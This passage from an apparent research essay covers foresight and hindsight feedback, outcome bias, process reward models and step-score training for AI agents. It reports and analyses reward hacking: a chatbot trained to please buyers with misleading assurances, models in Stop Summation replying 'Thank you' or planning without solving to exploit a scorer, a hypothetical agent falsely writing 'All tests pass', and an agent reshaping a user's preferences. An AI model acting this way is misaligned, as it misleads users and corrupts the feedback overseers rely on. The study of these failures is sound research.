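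Foresight value uses the person's own beliefs $b$, which the conversation may have shaped. Hindsight value uses a separate world model's predictions of the consequences, $P^W$, but is still an average over possible outcomes rather than an evaluation of a single outcome.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot's assurances make the shopper 95% sure that a television has 8K, so the foresight value of buying it is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$. If only 20% of such televisions have 8K, the hindsight value is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.60$. A more convincing sales pitch raises the foresight value without changing the television's resolution.

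Liang and colleagues trained one version of a shopping chatbot on judgments made right after the conversation, and another on judgments made after the customer had found out whether the purchase met their requirement. A larger language model, rather than people, supplied the judgments. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. As a check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 75%.

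Each of 200 people then received a requirement, questioned one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return what they had bought, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

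| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Ratings made before the outcome did not reveal that one chatbot was much worse. They correlated with utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not detectably for the other. How far we can trust foresight judgments may therefore depend on the system as well as on the people judging it. Developers may learn little from early ratings of a chatbot that has learned to please, even if such ratings are informative about an honest one.

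The study used only ten scenarios, with prewritten chatbot answers and no real money at stake. Judging in hindsight was also unusually easy, because a single fact determined whether the purchase was good.

Even so, hindsight judgments cover only the consequences that people see. In a simulated conversation that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for $950 and did not mention another for $770 that also had them. The customer would later learn that the dishwasher they bought had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper one had them too.

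People also have to stop watching at some point. If each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, Liang and colleagues show that judging after $N$ steps can misstate the difference in utility between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 3.1 after ten days and 0.05 after fifty. A user who judges the invoicing fix after a week may approve code that fails in February.

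### A good decision that turns out badly

The case for trusting hindsight is that the person knows more after the outcome. A shopper who lowers a rating after learning that the television lacks 8K is correcting a mistake, and it would be odd to tell a developer to keep the earlier rating.

But knowing the outcome can also distort a judgment. Suppose the invoicing agent proposes a fix with a 90% chance of success, and no available alternative is better. The user knows this and approves the fix, but it fails. The user may feel that approving it was a mistake, even though they had accepted a 10% chance of failure and nothing they have learned since could have helped them choose.

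Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed that people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. In one case, a physician chose an operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the odds and had been told to rate the quality of the thinking. The experimenters asked eight of the twenty students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, yet those seven also rated successful decisions higher. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this experiment with 692 people and also found that the outcome affected ratings.

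Outcomes also affect whom people trust with later decisions. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students imagined that a classmate was betting on red cards for both of them. The classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a loss suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards. But when the classmate won both bets, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. People who supervise agents may likewise give more freedom to a lucky agent than to a careful one.

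Sometimes a bad outcome is real evidence against a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what the decision maker knew, a failure can tell us something about it. Suppose the user can't tell whether the agent's plan is sound, with a 90% chance of success, or flawed, with a 30% chance, and considers both equally likely. After a failure, the probability that the plan was sound falls from 50% to

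$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 12.5\%.$$

This user should think less of the plan. A user who already knew that the chance of success was 90% should not.

### Averaging over what might have happened

A developer can use hindsight without rewarding luck by simulating many outcomes of the same plan, judging each one and averaging the judgments. Monte Carlo labelling also averages over many results. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the average for the 90% plan has a standard error of 0.30 with one outcome, 0.09 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred.

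The difference matters most when comparing plans. Suppose another plan has a 60% chance of success. If a judge sees one outcome of each plan, the 90% plan does worse 6% of the time and ties 58% of the time, so a judge who breaks ties at random picks the wrong plan 35% of the time. With ten outcomes of each, the error rate falls to about 5%. Training can also average over outcomes gradually, as in Liang and colleagues' method, which repeatedly samples outcomes and adjusts the model a little each time, so no single person has to review them all.

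Averaging removes luck but keeps people's attitudes to risk. In one of Baron and Hershey's gambles, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated taking the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 9.3 if the gamble would have won and 15.1 if it would have lost. Weighting these ratings by the odds gives

$$0.8(7.5) + 0.2(-6.5) = 4.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8(9.3) + 0.2(15.1) \approx 10.5.$$

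The certain $200 scores higher than the gamble, although the gamble pays $240 on average. We can't tell from the ratings whether this reflects ordinary caution, which a score should respect, or an excessive dislike of visible failures.

Averaging also doesn't remove the simulator's errors. If it gives the 90% plan a 60% chance of success, a thousand samples will only make the wrong estimate more precise. In Liang and colleagues' simulated tests, training with a weaker simulator still worked much better than training without one. In one comparison, average utility was −0.71 after training with immediate feedback, 0.18 after training with simulated hindsight from the large simulator, and 0.12 with a much smaller one.

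I would give neither judgment full authority, because they answer different questions. Hindsight is the better guide to how much each outcome is worth, but a decision should be judged by the odds when it was made, given what the decision maker knew or could have found out. Multiplying each outcome's worth by its odds and adding the results gives the first view's value, with hindsight judgments as the final rewards. By this standard, the agent whose 90% fix failed is not at fault, but the chatbot is, because it had the product details. An agent that deletes the only backup before editing the code is also at fault, even if nothing goes wrong and the user is delighted with the patch.

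### A wrong forecast or a change in what the person wants

A person may also change their mind because they now want something different. Let $U_0$ and $I_0$ be what the person wants and knows beforehand, and $U_1$ and $I_1$ what they want and know afterwards. The change in their judgment is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_1 \mid I_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_0 \mid I_0] = \big(\mathbb{E}[U_0 \mid I_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_0 \mid I_0]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[U_1 \mid I_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_0 \mid I_1]\big).$$

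The first bracket holds the person's wants fixed and updates their information. The second holds the information fixed and updates their wants.

Suppose the user expects a rewrite of the invoicing program's date handling to be worth 8 out of 10. The rewrite then breaks the export function, so by the user's original standards it is worth 5. A month later, the user has come to care about weekly reports, which the new code makes possible, and rates the rewrite 7. The rating is only 1 point lower than expected because the disappointing result took away 3 points and the user's new priorities added 2.

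If people's forecasts are right on average, the first bracket averages zero over many cases, because good and bad luck cancel. One failed plan is weak evidence about the forecast, but a consistent drop in ratings suggests that forecasts were too optimistic. In the shopping study, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point. The experimenters set the participants' requirement and kept it the same throughout, so a change in what participants wanted probably doesn't explain the drop. Outcome bias may have added to it if people punished failures more than they rewarded successes.

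Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether earlier and later judgments agree. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users of Claude.ai gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that this may expose a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but it may also reflect a lasting human wish to defer. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether users would later regret these conversations, which would make their approval a poor forecast of their later judgment, or really do want to defer, in which case their approval was not a mistake.

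Asking again later would help, but later approval is not always a good reason for a choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, examines the habit of justifying a choice by expecting to be glad of it. That expectation is a good reason when the person will be glad because the choice gave them what they wanted, but a weaker one when they will be glad only because the choice changed them. An agent could persuade an accountant that monthly totals don't matter, and the accountant might then be happy with a program that gets them wrong. A developer who rewards only later approval would reward the agent for this. Liang and colleagues' definitions avoid the problem by assuming that the person's preferences stay fixed.

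Developers could partly separate the two kinds of change by asking users in advance to rate several possible results, such as a patch that works but breaks the export function. If the user's later rating of the actual result matches the advance one, the user probably still wants the same things, and any disappointment comes from the forecast or from luck. If the ratings differ, the user may want something new or may have failed to imagine living with the result, especially if they only formed a preference when asked. Asking again just before the result arrives would show whether the user's standards had already changed.

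## Whether step scores agree with human step judgments and finished results

People also judge single steps, and a step can be correct or wrong whether or not the later work succeeds. In the invoicing example, suppose users would accept 60% of the patches before any of the steps below. The numbers in brackets show the share they would accept afterwards.

| | The work then usually succeeds | The work then usually fails |
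|---|---|---|
| **Correct step** | The agent searches for other copies of the faulty line (0.8) | The agent starts a sound rewrite of all the date handling, which it rarely manages to finish (0.2) |
| **Wrong step** | The agent renames a date function by accident, and the errors list every file that uses it, including the one with the second faulty line (0.9) | The agent reverses the date comparison, and no test covers it (0.1) |

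A reviewer who checks whether each step is correct would approve the rewrite and reject the accidental renaming. Scoring the steps by a forecast of acceptance would put the renaming above the rewrite, because the renaming raises the chance of acceptance by 0.3 and the rewrite lowers it by 0.4.

A step's value can also reflect the state of the solution before the step. A correct step in an already ruined solution has a low value, and a mistake in a problem so easy that the model always recovers has a high one. Measuring the change in value removes this effect, but the rewrite and the renaming would still be misclassified.

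### Labels from continuations and labels from people

Math-Shepherd's hard labelling marks a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If a model recovers from a certain mistake 20% of the time, this method will mark the mistake as correct in $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$ of cases. If a problem is so hard that the model succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, it will mark the step as wrong in $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of cases. A stronger model makes the first error more common and the second less common.

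Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made an early comparison of training on feedback about steps and training on final answers alone in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using grade-school problems. Human annotators marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Both methods produced about the same number of correct answers, but with training on final answers alone, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. The best system reduced the share of correct answers with a reasoning error to 3.4%, from the previous best of 14.0%.

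One of their scorers was trained only to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels about 85% of the time, but with whether the final answer was actually right only about 77% of the time. They suspected that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer in advance. On problems this simple, most mistakes lead to wrong answers, so a scorer trained on final results can learn to spot mistakes.

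*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this still works on harder problems. It contains 3,400 solutions, many to competition and Olympiad problems, in which human experts marked the earliest mistake or confirmed that there was none. A scorer has to do the same. If it finds the right step in a share $a$ of the faulty solutions and clears a share $b$ of the correct ones, its result is

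$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A scorer that never flags a mistake gets zero, no matter how many correct solutions it accepts. The Math-Shepherd scorer averaged 31.5 out of 100, while a scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5. The two scorers started from different language models, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training the same model on different labels. Human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench with the fewest examples, followed by labels from a language model judge and then continuation labels. But when the scorers picked one of eight finished solutions and only the final answer counted, the scorer trained on continuation labels did at least as well as the one trained on human labels.

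The bottom-left cell of the table helps to explain this reversal. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zhang and colleagues found faulty reasoning in about 5% on grade-school problems and about 43% on the hardest set. A scorer that accepts these flawed solutions is not penalized when only the final answer counts, but it fails when tested on whether each step is right. The choice of labels therefore depends on whether a developer wants to judge final answers or individual steps.

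To fix this, they kept a training solution only if the continuation labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. The two methods agreed on only about 40% of the solutions. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on the remaining data reached 73.5 on ProcessBench. The filter probably removes many correct steps that are unlikely to lead to a correct answer, and many mistakes that are still likely to lead to one.

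*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether automatic methods can find the step that people blame for an agent's failure. People read failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition combines the two dimensions of the table, because a mistake that made no difference to the result does not count. In the invoicing run, the decisive error would be handing over the patch too early, not the correct edit before it. The best automatic method found the decisive error only 14.2% of the time. The language models tested are now old, and all the runs were failures, so the test did not measure how well these methods find mistakes in runs that ended well.

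### Scores trained on whole answers and used on steps

Gao and colleagues argue that Yuan and colleagues' implicit scorer is used differently from how it is trained. Training adjusts the sum of the log-ratios over a whole response until it predicts whether the answer is correct. A search or a training algorithm then uses the sum for a prefix or a single step, though these partial sums were never checked during training. A scorer could put most of the credit on a formatting habit that is common in correct solutions and still fit the results.

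This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' proof that the score of a prefix is an average over the scores of its possible continuations. That average includes every continuation, but the scorer is trained on very few of them. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained on one correct and one incorrect response per problem. If the scorer gives wrong scores to responses outside its training data, the average for the prefix will be wrong too.

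Their alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), is the scorer that labels every prefix with the run's final result. It keeps the log-ratios but, because sums tend to grow with length, uses the average per token,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the scorer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Training pushes this average above a positive margin at every point of a response that ended correctly, and below the corresponding negative margin at every point of one that did not. The margin separates good prefixes from bad ones more sharply, but it also means that the score is not a calibrated probability.

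The table compares the two scorers on ProcessBench and on choosing among 4, 16 or 64 finished solutions to problems from two mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | ProcessBench, implicit scorer | ProcessBench, IPVRM | Choosing solutions, implicit scorer | Choosing solutions, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
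| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |

Training on prefixes helped much more with finding mistakes than with choosing finished solutions, as expected if the original scorer is weak mainly at scoring parts of solutions. But a difference in format may explain part of the gap. The scorers learned from solutions with labelled stages of reasoning, and the finished solutions they chose among had the same format, while ProcessBench's solutions look different. Gao and colleagues used the log-ratio of the current step alone for the ProcessBench comparison, because this worked better than the sum of log-ratios up to that step. IPVRM trains on averages over prefixes, so it does not directly train this number either.

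Another experiment again shows that finding mistakes and predicting results are different tasks. Giving early prefixes more weight in training raised the smallest model's ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 40.1, while giving late prefixes more weight lowered it to 37.2. Late weighting was best for choosing finished solutions to MATH problems, with 46.5% accuracy, compared with 45.2% for equal weighting and 43.1% for early weighting.

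Gao and colleagues also checked IPVRM's scores against actual continuations. They cut solutions at random points, tried the five likeliest next tokens and completed each of the 2,500 resulting branches once. The prefix score ranked a successful branch above a failed one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The change in score from the one new token had almost no correlation with success (0.02). One token rarely decides the result and one completion is a noisy measure, so a low correlation was likely even for a good scorer. Still, these small changes can't be relied on as estimates of how much each token matters.

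### Does a partial score predict the final score?

Ordinary reward models are trained on human comparisons of finished responses. There is no correct answer to check these responses against, so researchers often compare a reward model's score for part of a response with its score for the whole.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They think a reward model can judge unfinished text if the text stops at a sensible place. Their method cuts the text where the language model is highly uncertain about the next token. The next token within a phrase is usually easy to predict, so high uncertainty suggests that a new unit of meaning is about to start. On responses of up to 128 tokens, scores for prefixes cut this way correlated more strongly with final scores than scores for fixed-length prefixes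 did.

Li and colleagues conclude that a reward model's score at these points approximates the value under the original language model. But when they generated responses at random, longer prefixes scored higher on average, which counts against that conclusion. Average value cannot rise with length, because the value of a prefix has to equal the average of the values of its possible continuations. Their method sensibly compensates with an acceptance threshold that rises with length, but a search that compared prefixes of different lengths without such a correction would favour the longer ones.

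*Adaptive Blockwise Search* obtained its correlations of 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third using 32-token blocks, without looking for sensible places to stop. The rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.84. But responses were at most 128 tokens long, so the score after the third block covered at least three-quarters of each response. The 0.51 is therefore the better guide to how informative an early score is.

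Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *TreeBoN*. They followed a reward model's score sentence by sentence and found large swings. In an answer about estimating variance, the score fell by 6.13 at the words "you can use the following formula" and rose by 4.12 two lines later, where the explanation of the symbols began. In another answer, the word "Example:" added 3.05 points.

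Swings alone don't show that a score is a bad forecast, since a good forecast also moves when something important happens. But here, anyone who reads that a formula follows will expect one, so a forecast should hardly change. The reward model apparently scored the text as a finished answer that stops at a colon.

Qiu and colleagues then repeated Li and colleagues' test with the same reward model and uncertainty threshold, but on responses of up to 192 tokens to a single prompt. Scores for roughly the first third of each response barely correlated with the final scores. The correlation was slightly higher when they cut responses at semantic boundaries than when they cut at exactly one-third.

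### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues used the same reward model, so it cannot explain why their results disagree. Segment boundaries cannot explain much of the disagreement either, because Qiu and colleagues used the same rule to find them and gained little. Li and colleagues also tried ending segments at full stops. The resulting responses scored slightly higher with the reward model and two language-model judges, but took more compute to produce. Ending segments at sensible places probably helps, but the exact method for choosing those places seems to matter little.

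Length explains more of the difference between the studies' results. In both favourable studies, the correlation rises as the prefix covers more of the response, and one of Li and colleagues' tests leaves out only the last segment of responses that typically have five to ten segments. Qiu and colleagues scored only the first third of each response, and their responses could be 50% longer.

The choice of prompts may matter just as much. The favourable studies seem to pool responses to many different prompts, while Qiu and colleagues compared responses to one. Suppose a reward model's partial and final scores both contain a part that depends only on the prompt, because some requests get high scores whatever the answer. Suppose the rest of the partial score is unrelated to the rest of the final score, and all these parts vary equally. Then

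$$\text{correlation across prompts} = \frac{1}{1+1} = 0.5, \qquad \text{correlation within one prompt} = 0.$$

The first correlation nearly matches the one *Adaptive Blockwise Search* found after one block. This does not prove that differences between prompts produced that paper's result, but a search compares responses to the same prompt, so only the correlation within a prompt is useful to it. A single prompt is too little evidence to show that this correlation is generally absent.

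Step scores can also be tested by using them to guide a search. Qiu and colleagues' method grows a tree of partial responses and drops the low-scoring branches. When the scores came from an ordinary reward model, GPT-4 preferred the results to those of picking the best of many complete responses only 51–53% of the time. When the scores were log-ratios from a model trained by direct preference optimization, with more weight on early tokens, the figure was about 64% for responses of up to 192 tokens. It fell to 51% at 768 tokens, so these scores gave little advantage on long responses.

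### Two requirements that can conflict

*From Outcomes to Processes* sets out two requirements for scoring partial text. Score consistency requires that if one finished response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. Preference consistency requires that scores for partial text match what people think of it.

With score consistency, a search could build the best response one token at a time. Every prefix of that response would score at least as high as any rival, so the search would never have a reason to choose a different one. But consistency can also force ties, which give a search no guidance. Suppose one opening can lead to patches that score 9 or 1, and another always leads to a patch that scores 5. The first opening must score at least as high as the second because 9 is more than 5, but the second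 must also score at least as high as the first because 5 is more than 1, so the two must tie. A forecast avoids this problem by weighting each ending by its probability.

The two requirements can also conflict. Suppose the coding agent writes two closing messages. One begins "My first fix was wrong" and then describes a thorough repair. The other begins "Everything now works" and then describes a repair that misses the second file. The user prefers the first message as a whole, so score consistency requires its opening to score higher. A person who saw only the openings might well prefer the second.

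*From Outcomes to Processes* measured how often judgments of a response's beginning conflict with human preferences between full responses. It took pairs of responses that people had already compared and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, judge which beginning was better. The models' choices matched the human preference less than 45% of the time when they saw the first 5 tokens, and less than 65% of the time when they saw the first 50. Five tokens give little basis for a judgment, so the first figure may mostly reflect arbitrary choices.

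The same pairs allow a rare comparison of partial scores with human verdicts on finished text. Reward models gave the higher score to the beginning of the preferred response 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Even on finished pairs, the reward model in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments agreed with people only 71% of the time, so perfect agreement is not a realistic standard. The scores for beginnings therefore contain a little information about the final verdict. These comparisons cover only responses to the same prompt.

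SP-PRM, the method in *From Outcomes to Processes*, trains a scorer on prefixes that are given the label of the finished response. It keeps a pair of prefixes only if an existing reward model, which stands in for human opinion, also prefers the one from the better finished response. It would probably discard the pair in the example of the two messages. The scorer thus learns from cases in which the two requirements agree, and the method doesn't decide which should take priority when they conflict.

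Dropping the misleading cases still helped. With a 3-billion-parameter model writing in chunks, GPT-4 rated the guided responses at least as good as unguided ones 68.0% of the time when the original reward model chose the chunks. Training the reward model for score consistency alone, using all the inherited labels, lowered this to 64.7%. Training with the misleading cases filtered out raised it to 74.3%. Some of the resulting text was repetitive, including a recipe that ended "Serve serve serve."

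### Agreement with the same model's final score

A high correlation between partial and final scores would not show that either matches people's judgments. If a reward model scored every response by its first sentence, its partial scores would equal its final scores from the end of that sentence on, even if the rest of the response were dangerous. A reward model that scored only politeness would also show a high correlation, because polite openings usually lead to polite endings.

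The correlations we do have allow a rough calculation. If partial and final scores have a correlation of $a$, and final scores and human ratings a correlation of $b$, then the correlation between partial scores and human ratings must lie between

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

If $a$ is the 0.51 from *Adaptive Blockwise Search* and $b$ is the 0.43 from *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared one reward model's scores with human ratings of finished responses, the range is −0.56 to almost 1. This is only an illustration, because the two values come from different models and data. Even with $a = 0.97$, the range is 0.20 to 0.64.

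Only human judgments can narrow this range. In a small check by Rashid and colleagues, a reward model agreed with people about whole summaries but not about shortened ones, so agreement on finished responses may not extend to partial ones. In a larger test, one group of people could judge prefixes and another could judge the finished responses. The partial scores could then be compared with both sets of judgments, separately for each prompt.

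## What happens when a system is trained on the scores

Tests of a scorer measure how well it predicts the results of runs that an agent already produces. Training the agent on the scores shifts its runs toward whatever scores higher. A scorer that was accurate before training can therefore be wrong afterwards, even though it hasn't changed.

Suppose that 30% of the invoicing agent's half-finished runs contain the sentence "All tests pass", usually because the agent has run the tests. Users later accept 80% of the patches from these runs and 50% of the patches from the others. A scorer that gives 0.8 to runs with the sentence and 0.5 to runs without it is perfectly calibrated. If developers now train the agent on this score, the cheapest way to raise it is to write the sentence every time, whether or not the tests have run. Every run then scores 0.8, but the work is no better, and users accept

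$$0.3(0.8) + 0.7(0.5) = 0.59.$$

Random errors cause a similar problem when a system picks the highest-scoring of many candidates. If 100 half-finished fixes are all worth 0.6, and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.85. Training repeats this selection over thousands of runs and reinforces whatever earned high scores.

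### Adding up values rewards delay

Even exact scores can mislead training if developers add them up in the wrong way. Suppose the invoicing fix starts with a value of 0.5. A slow agent takes three steps, and the work is worth 0.6 after each one. A fast agent takes one step, which finds the second faulty line and raises the value to 0.9.

| | Value after each step | Sum of values | Sum of changes in value |
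|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agent | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.1 |
| Fast agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The slow agent earns twice as much when the reward is the value itself, and it could earn still more by reading files it doesn't need. Discounting later rewards doesn't solve this. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the slow agent still earns 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 ≈ 1.63. Rewarding the change in value ranks the two agents correctly, because idle steps earn nothing.

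Rewarding changes in the score is a form of potential-based shaping, so the rewards over a complete run add up to the final reward minus the starting score. This limits what an agent can gain from errors in the score. If writing "All tests pass" falsely raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent receives 0.3 at that step. If the user then rejects the patch, the last change is −0.8 and the total is −0.5, the same as it would have been without the sentence.

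The correction works only if the run reaches a verdict and training counts the later loss against the earlier step. If developers stop runs early, or reward each step only for its own change in score, the agent keeps the 0.3.

### Step scores that models learned to exploit

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) investigated why training on step scores so often fails. They used mathematics problems and measured success by correct final answers. They trained their process reward model on PRM800K's human step labels. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of the earlier scorer trained on the same labels, which made it good by the standards of the time.

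One wrong solution from their training runs shows what went wrong. It had nine steps, of which the first three only planned the work, and the scorer gave them

$$0.97,\ 0.75,\ 0.99,\ 0.90,\ -0.53,\ 0.70,\ -0.70,\ -0.22,\ -0.32.$$

The scorer correctly gave low scores to the faulty steps. But standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of all scores from that point on, which is 2.54 for the first step, 1.57 for the second, 0.82 for the third, and negative for every later step. Training on this solution therefore makes the planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at about training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

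Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) \ \text{ if } t \le w, \qquad G_t = 0 \ \text{ if } t > w.$$

In the example, the first seven steps all receive −0.70. An extra harmless step cannot raise a minimum, so padding no longer increases the reward. In practice, training used a smoothed version of this rule, which penalized the first wrong step most. Step scores alone brought the model to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers, and took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

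These figures come from the best version of the model saved during training. At around step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the scores kept rising. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer reads a solution from left to right and cannot detect that no more text will follow. "Thank you" contains no mathematical mistake, so it deserves no penalty as the opening of a solution. The model was therefore submitting as a finished answer what the scorer had rated as the start of one. Taking a minimum probably made this worse, since a reply with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score.

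This failure occurred in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. Another failure came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts to decide whether a response did better than expected. One version penalised responses with more steps, and the model began to write everything as a single step, which left the scorer with no separate steps to judge.

The best remedy was to check the final answer on a tenth of the problems, about 800 out of 8,000. Training then stayed stable, and average accuracy reached 53.3%, up from 49.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the five benchmarks, but two other base models also gained 2 to 3 points. Training on summed scores collapsed just as early with answer checks as without them. The checks themselves can also fail. In a run that gave step scores twice the weight, the checker began to pass long, repetitive solutions that happened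 to contain the right answer, and training collapsed within five steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained mainly on checkable answers, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model finds ways to score well without doing the task, so developers must keep retraining the scorer. The account is short, gives no measurements, and says that these failures don't prove the approach can't work.

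According to *DeepSeek-R1*, process reward models are still good at choosing among finished responses and guiding a search. That makes sense, because choosing among a few responses from a fixed model exploits a scorer's errors far less than thousands of training updates do. Training on step scores can also help. Wang and colleagues improved a model's accuracy by using Math-Shepherd's scores as rewards, but experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that such gains can be temporary.

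It is unclear how well the remedy transfers to human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* found that fixed rules and comparisons with a known answer resist exploitation, but that such comparisons don't extend well to open-ended writing, where correctness is more subjective. The nearest equivalent for the invoicing agent would be to have users judge the finished patch in some training runs. A tenth of the runs may not be enough, because users disagree, which makes their judgments less consistent than an answer key.

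### Training on coding runs that stop early

The most favourable evidence comes from *Before the Rollout Ends*, whose predictor, Contextual Early Reward, also works as a training signal. For each coding task, a strong language model first compares old runs whose test results are known and writes a list of weighted criteria, such as whether the agent found the faulty code or checked its edit. During training, the agent makes eight attempts at the task. Each attempt ends after 40 steps, and its patch is never tested. A cheaper model scores the unfinished attempts against the criteria, and each attempt's reward is its score minus the group's average.

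Scores used for training don't need to be as accurate as scores used for a forecast, because an error shared by all eight attempts cancels out. The scores can all be far too high, as long as they are too high by the same amount.

The experiment trained a 9-billion-parameter model on real bugs from open-source projects. It repeated the whole procedure on three splits of the data, each with 250 training and 200 test tasks. The outcome was whether the finished patch passed the project's tests. No user or maintainer judged the patches.

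| Training method | Test tasks solved (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.5% ± 0.8 |
| Full runs, rewarded by final tests | 49.7% ± 1.1 |
| Full runs, rewarded by final tests, updating only on the first 40 steps | 49.8% ± 0.8 |
| Runs stopped at 40 steps, rewarded by early scores | 51.6% ± 0.9 |

Training on the early scores also used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the one-time work of producing the old runs and the criteria. The intervals cover only the variation between repeated test attempts, not the variation from training the same model again, so a lead of 1.9 points is weak evidence that early scores are better than final tests. The comparison also favored the early scores because a much stronger model wrote the criteria. It is safer to conclude that early scores did about as well as final tests with fewer training tokens.

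Stopping even earlier worked less well. On one of the three splits, agents trained on 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps solved 48.1%, 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.7% of the test tasks. In a sample of runs, the typical agent made its first edit at step 22 and first checked an edit at step 28, so after 10 steps there was often nothing to judge except which files the agent had opened.

The scores did this well even though they often disagreed with the final results. Across 21,938 pairs of attempts where only one passed the tests, the early score favoured the successful attempt only 60.9% of the time. *Before the Rollout Ends* suggests that the judge may have made mistakes, that the tests may have missed good work the judge noticed, or that something after step 40 may have decided the result.

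The last explanation could account for a lot of the disagreement. Suppose one unfinished fix has a 60% chance of success and another has a 40% chance. Among the cases in which exactly one of them succeeds, the better fix is the successful one in

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4} \approx 69\%$$

of cases. Even a perfect forecast would therefore disagree with the results 31% of the time, and if the chances were 55% and 45%, it would disagree about 40% of the time. So 60.9% could come from an excellent judge of nearly equal attempts or from a poor judge of very unequal ones. Finishing each attempt many times would show which. Testing the second explanation would require people to review the work, and METR's finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing patches suggests that it deserves a test.

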